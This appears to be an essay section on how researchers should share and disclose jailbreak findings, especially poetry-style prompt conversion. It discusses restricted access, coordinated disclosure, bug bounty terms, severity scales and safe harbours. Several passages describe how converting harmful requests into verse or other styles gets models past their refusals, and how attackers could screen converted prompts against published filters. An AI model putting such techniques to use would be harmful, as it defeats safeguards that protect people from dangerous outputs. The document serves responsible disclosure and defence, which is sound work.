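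The survey provides only indirect evidence about jailbreak research, because Lent and colleagues searched for papers on three other kinds of attack: altered inputs that mislead a model, hidden weaknesses planted during training, and the recovery of private data. Many of the papers studied older open models such as BERT, for which a private warning may have seemed pointless. Some researchers may also have given a warning without mentioning it.

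Readers could not get working code for 36% of the papers because the paper gave no link, the link was broken, or the repository was empty. The code is equally unavailable whether a team withheld it after weighing the risks or never got round to uploading it. Readers often cannot tell which happened, so the 36% should not be read as the share of researchers who were being careful.

Researchers also disagreed about whether their work carried any risk. Some who proposed defences thought nobody could misuse them, while others noted that attackers could study a defence to get around it. The second view is more plausible for filters against styled prompts. If a developer publishes such a filter, an attacker can run converted prompts through it privately and send only those that pass. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar case with Grover, a fake-news generator built for research. When its makers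 removed the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect.

Standard checklists do not help much. Lent and colleagues discuss one from 2023 in which researchers answer whether their work could serve military purposes, harm people or manipulate them. For security research the answer is nearly always yes, so the answers don't distinguish harmless releases from dangerous ones. Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers plan for possible harms from the start and explain in the paper why they released or withheld their code. Researchers who decide the code is too dangerous to release should also consider whether to publish the paper.

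Owiredu-Ashley's choice to release the attacker model is questionable, but the author explains what he or she withheld, and why, better than most. Readers can therefore disagree with the reasons.

### Access on request

Researchers can share some material only with people they have reason to trust, as a middle course between publication and secrecy. The Partnership on AI calls this an "ask for access" policy, and says it lets others criticise, reproduce and extend the work while making misuse less likely. It suits effective rewriting instructions and converted prompts about severe hazards, because both are valuable for replication but dangerous if misused. The finding, a harmless illustration and a general description are usually safe enough to publish, and readers need them to judge whether the rest is worth requesting.

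If material is shared only with researchers, somebody has to decide who qualifies. The Partnership on AI points out that anyone can claim to be a researcher, that checking such claims takes resources, and that refusals can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. Owiredu-Ashley promises some material to "verified AI safety researchers" but does not say how verification works. A simple rule, such as requiring a post at a university or a large company, would be easy to apply but would exclude independent researchers, including Owiredu-Ashley.

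Such a rule could also narrow what gets tested. English appeared in 97% of the papers that Lent and colleagues surveyed, and only one dealt with a language they considered truly low-resource, Tibetan. The people best able to test a converter in a neglected language may not work at a well-known laboratory.

Sharing copies becomes riskier as the number of recipients grows. Suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the prompts, and that these chances are independent. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is:

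1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39, or 39%

A leaked text file cannot be recalled. The Partnership on AI suggests terms that forbid recipients to pass material on or use it for other purposes, but notes that such terms are hard to enforce. The terms would probably deter a careless recipient more than a malicious one.

Researchers can avoid handing out copies of the converter by running it as a service. The Partnership on AI describes this approach for AI systems in general, where users send requests through an interface and the owner limits how many they can make. A laboratory could keep the converter's rewriting instruction on its own server, accept seeds only from an approved list, and return the converted prompts. Other scientists could then use those prompts to try new target models and new judges. A user who collected enough pairs of seeds and conversions might still train a substitute converter, so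 the limit on requests would matter even if every seed were harmless.

A laboratory could withhold the converted prompts and return only the scores, which is roughly how MLCommons uses its private prompts. This protects the material better than any agreement with recipients, but outsiders have to trust the laboratory that the prompts kept their meaning after conversion. An independent auditor who could read a random sample would remove much of that doubt.

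Access can also change over time. The Partnership on AI lists several arrangements, including a release date announced in advance, release in stages, and a fixed date for reconsidering the decision. For converted prompts, a date for reconsideration seems most sensible, because some old attacks still work on newer models. On that date, the researchers could test the prompts on current models, publish the ones that no longer get harmful answers, and withhold the rest.

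If researchers delay releasing their prompts, nobody can be sure that the prompts released later are the ones they tested. The Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of a delayed paper so that its authors can claim credit for it later. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the string. Researchers could do the same with their converted prompts. The hash would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and once the prompts were released, anyone could use it to check that the researchers had not swapped or edited them.

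## How should a finding reach developers and the public?

Security researchers usually warn the developer privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It would suit findings about style too, but few AI developers have a channel that accepts them, and nobody has agreed on what would count as a fix.

### How coordinated disclosure works

The researcher first sends the developer enough detail to reproduce the flaw. During an embargo, normally of a few months, the researcher can warn other affected companies but not the public. The developer fixes the flaw and releases the fix, and then the researcher publishes. Because the embargo ends on a known date, a developer that ignores the report will eventually have to explain itself publicly.

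In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used flaws in the software behind OpenAI's community forum to get into users' ChatGPT accounts, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that they told OpenAI, which paid them $6,500, a reward known as a bug bounty, and said it had fixed the flaws. Both sides could check the repair by repeating the attack to see whether it still worked.

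Some flaws affect many companies at once, and the researcher may not know every company affected. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between. It receives the report, works with the companies on repairs, arranges the embargo and publishes an advisory afterwards. No single company owns the finding, so none can suppress it indefinitely. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls for a similar system for jailbreaks, mainly for this reason.

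*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) has already proposed adapting the established system for disclosing software flaws to machine learning. It contrasts that system with the improvised reporting of AI flaws.

### What would count as a fix?

A developer who learned of the poetry study could block the reported poems, train the model to refuse harmful requests in verse, or try to make it refuse them in any style. Blocking the poems is quick but protects almost nobody, since a converter can write more. A model that refused harmful requests in any style would solve the problem, but nobody has published a defence that achieves this. Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the study, says in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that a text can be rewritten in infinitely many ways and not every version will look as alarming as the original.

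Anthropic's response to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 gives an idea of what a developer can achieve quickly. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks, which it says blocks that one technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests from ordinary users, and Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

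A fix for verse could work the same way. If unsafe answers to new poems fell from 43% to 4% and the model still answered harmless poems, it would be fair to call the problem with verse fixed, even if harmful requests written as tales still drew unsafe answers.

Researchers can make such a comparison easier by including a rate in their initial report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, proposes that reports about a model's outputs should state how often the bad output appears. The researcher and developer could then agree at the start of the embargo on how far the rate has to fall.

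A rate also helps the developer confirm the report. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company's staff explain that when they cannot reproduce a failure, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only once in a hundred tries. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure at least once, they would need about 300 independent tries:

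1 − 0.99^299 = 0.95

Findings about style are much easier to confirm. If a model responds unsafely to 43% of converted poems, and the responses are independent, a developer who tests six poems has a 97% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response. The developer therefore has little reason to dismiss such a report as unrepeatable.

The length of the embargo is harder to settle. An embargo that lasts until the developer has repaired the general weakness may never end. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) reports that Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also runs an AI security company, expects guardrails to remain a challenge for some time. A date fixed in advance seems better, and a few months should be enough to add a filter for one style.

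### What happened after the poetry study

Icaro Lab's researchers say they contacted all the companies before publishing. Bisconti told reporters that only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings (eWeek, *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, 2025). Euronews (2025) adds that the researchers offered the companies the full dataset. Both reports, published on 1 December 2025, seem to rely on the researchers for the claim that no other company replied.

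Meta declined to comment. eWeek reports that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, said the company was updating its safety filters to "look past the artistic nature of content". She gave no date or test result, and no published result shows that the update worked. The following April, Google's models still did badly on the humanities benchmark. This doesn't prove that the update failed, because the benchmark is a different test and may not have included every filter in Google's consumer products.

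DW's interview with Pierucci, two weeks after the first reports, mentions no further replies. According to MLex, five of the nine companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google) had signed the safety commitments in the European Union's voluntary code of practice. If the researchers are right, four of those five did not answer a private report about a weakness in their safeguards. The European Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until August 2026, so at the time a company risked little by ignoring the message.

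A company can also act on a report without answering it. Neither eWeek nor Euronews says when the researchers sent their messages or which addresses they used, and a message to a general inbox may never have reached anyone who works on refusals. Barton-Cooper also received only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, to xAI in October 2025, a month before the poetry paper appeared. He had used the address the company gives for such problems and included screenshots of extremely harmful answers.

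Researchers could make these episodes easier to judge, without helping attackers, by including a short timeline in the paper with the date of each message, the kind of contact, any reply, and the result of a retest.

### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several model families. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers and for the EU's AI Office. They know the reporting process from experience, but they are also advocates, and FAR.AI might get more work if companies adopted their proposals.

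Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Existing programmes almost always require a broad non-disclosure agreement, and developers grade reports by criteria that outsiders cannot see. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes.

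The companies' own pages largely support these complaints. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants must be accepted and sign an NDA. Under the programme's predecessor, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000, grades submissions by an internal rubric and forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

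Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks is much more open, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge. The table compares the four programmes with the clearest publication terms.

| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Payment for a jailbreak | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal ones that defeat its biosafety questions | Up to $50,000 | An NDA applies |
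| Anthropic, biology | Universal ones that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | The finding, once both sides have agreed the timing |
| Google, AI products | None | None | Other flaws, after reasonable notice |

A researcher with a style converter would struggle to use any of these programmes. OpenAI's April challenge required one prompt that would get all five of its biology questions answered. A converter writes a different prompt for each question, so it might not qualify even if it succeeded every time. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique, so a converter could qualify, but only if it got detailed biological information past the company's classifiers. Neither biology programme covers the finding that verse makes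 models more likely to help with fraud or violate someone's privacy.

OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for misuse of its agents, leaks of company information and account abuse. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from it but may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps". A model's general sensitivity to style would probably not qualify, because no discrete step removes it.

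In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top reward in its bug bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The company also plans a security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Higher rewards do not help researchers if a programme excludes their kind of finding, but the sprint might be a chance to test unusual styles.

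#### The case for narrower agreements

NDAs have a legitimate purpose, because somebody might use a jailbreak to do serious harm if a researcher published it before the developer could respond. That risk justifies a temporary agreement about the prompts and harmful answers, but Anthropic's biology terms have no end date and also cover resolved jailbreaks.

Most companies' models share the weakness to style conversion, so the most damaging restriction may be one that stops a researcher from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether someone who reports such a flaw to one company under an NDA may tell the others. If they may not, the report could protect that company's users while leaving other companies' users exposed.

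One proposal is for agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would work well for a converter, since the general finding is much safer to publish than the instruction or the prompts.

They also want developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. They ask companies to share jailbreak data with each other regularly, and they want reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many hazards. Both biology programmes were already ongoing when the essay appeared in August 2026, so the narrow range of hazards covered is now a bigger gap than when the channels are open.

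Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. They cite legal scholars who warned of this incentive in 2024. They also cite OpenAI's support for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, which it gave in April 2026 and later withdrew. That support is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that it or any other company left a report unanswered for that reason.

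### Google's case against a jailbreak bounty

Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks when it extended its reward programme to generative AI. A year later, its staff explained that a jailbreak's impact is hard to assess because it typically affects only the user's own session. They also said it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays the first person to report a flaw. They added that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

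Duplicates are a real problem for style conversion, because if one researcher reports a sonnet and another a limerick, Google would have to decide whether they had found one flaw or two. But the difficulty is in deciding whom to pay, and a company can accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. The point about the user's own session is weaker, because someone who asks for help with a weapon is not the likely victim, so the harm would happen outside the session.

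In October 2025 Google set up a separate reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek reports that it covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information, but not harmful content. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say users should report such content through the feedback buttons in Google's products. The buttons record the context and model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

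When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it, and the thumbs-down option gave no acknowledgement. They also argue that repairs need not take long, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Both sides are partly right about repairs. The rapid-response experiments described earlier support Barton-Cooper and Gleave for attacks that resemble the examples, but protection weakened when the attacks changed. Developers might have a filter for verse ready in weeks, but training a model to refuse harmful requests across styles probably needs the long-term work that Google describes.

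Developers should still have a channel for detailed reports, even if repairs are slow. The main evidence from a conversion test is a comparison between two sets of prompts, and a researcher cannot submit a comparison by flagging one answer at a time. Google already has suitable rules on publication. Its staff write that "we buy bugs, not silence" and ask only for reasonable notice before a researcher discloses a flaw. Applying the same rules to jailbreaks, with or without a reward, would answer much of the criticism.

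### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The Fable 5 jailbreak became a public dispute because Anthropic and the US government had no shared scale for judging its severity. The government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

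Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
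- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, the result is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

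A verse converter would probably score high on ease, since it needs only one message and no special skill. Its capability gain is unknown, so experts would have to read the answers before anyone could assign a level.

Publishing a technique can raise its level, because the rubric gives it zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score once it is public. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but a developer could cite it as a reason to keep a finding secret. The rubric would be harder to use that way if it also recorded how long the developer had known about the flaw. Assessors may also raise the level when no repair is available in the near term, which could apply to a general sensitivity to style.

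The scale covers only cybersecurity, and the company that led its development has an interest in lower ratings. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government assess jailbreaks instead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other models, judge how dangerous they are and authorise public disclosure.

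CNAS's criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. One-pass style conversion has mostly been tested in single exchanges so far, so the published results would support only a low score for depth. Government assessors would have less commercial interest in the rating than a developer. But an agency with the power to authorise disclosure could also refuse it, so researchers would need a deadline or a right of appeal to avoid replacing a company's veto with a government one.

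### One report for many developers

A flaw that affects several developers' models needs a common reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one rubric and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund the developers pay into, and release statistics on how often each company's models failed and how long repairs took.

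Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one report into a form that many organisations can use. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. For the accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI*, the team studied 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. At launch, the tool was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

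One route is to report the finding to CERT/CC, whose experts review it and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE identifier, the standard public label for a software vulnerability. For style conversion, they would face Google's question about sonnets and limericks. A single identifier covering every change of style would be too vague to guide repairs, but giving each genre its own would create an endless list. An identifier for each tested converter, published with its success rates, might be a workable compromise.

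Icaro Lab could have used such a service to send one report to all nine companies and have an outside body record who answered, though the service could not have forced anyone to reply. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models were among those that failed most often on verse, might also have been unwilling to work with a coordinator in the United States. That possibility is a reason to have an international body, or at least partners in several countries.

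Companies can also pass reports to each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much its members use the agreement, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a report to one company reaches the others.

### Legal protection for testers

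Anyone who sends a chatbot 1,200 harmful requests is likely to breach its terms of use, even if they mean to warn the developer. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish or sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, describes safe harbours as a cornerstone of software flaw reporting and wants them for AI. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, also call for stronger legal protection. HackerOne hosts such programmes too, including Anthropic's, so both it and Bugcrowd would benefit if more developers invited outside testing.

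Existing protections may not cover jailbreak testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that safe harbours are often part of security programmes that exclude jailbreaks, so testers cannot be sure they are covered. Anthropic gives participants in its biology programme a free version of the model for authorised attacks, but only people the company has accepted can take part. Google's prohibited-use policy has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and Google staff say security researchers can rely on it when they report problems through the feedback buttons.

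A conversion study needs broader protection than this. The researchers have to send harmful requests in bulk, keep the answers long enough to check the labels, and repeat the test after a fix. If a company suspends their accounts after the first hundred prompts, they cannot measure a success rate or check whether the fix worked.
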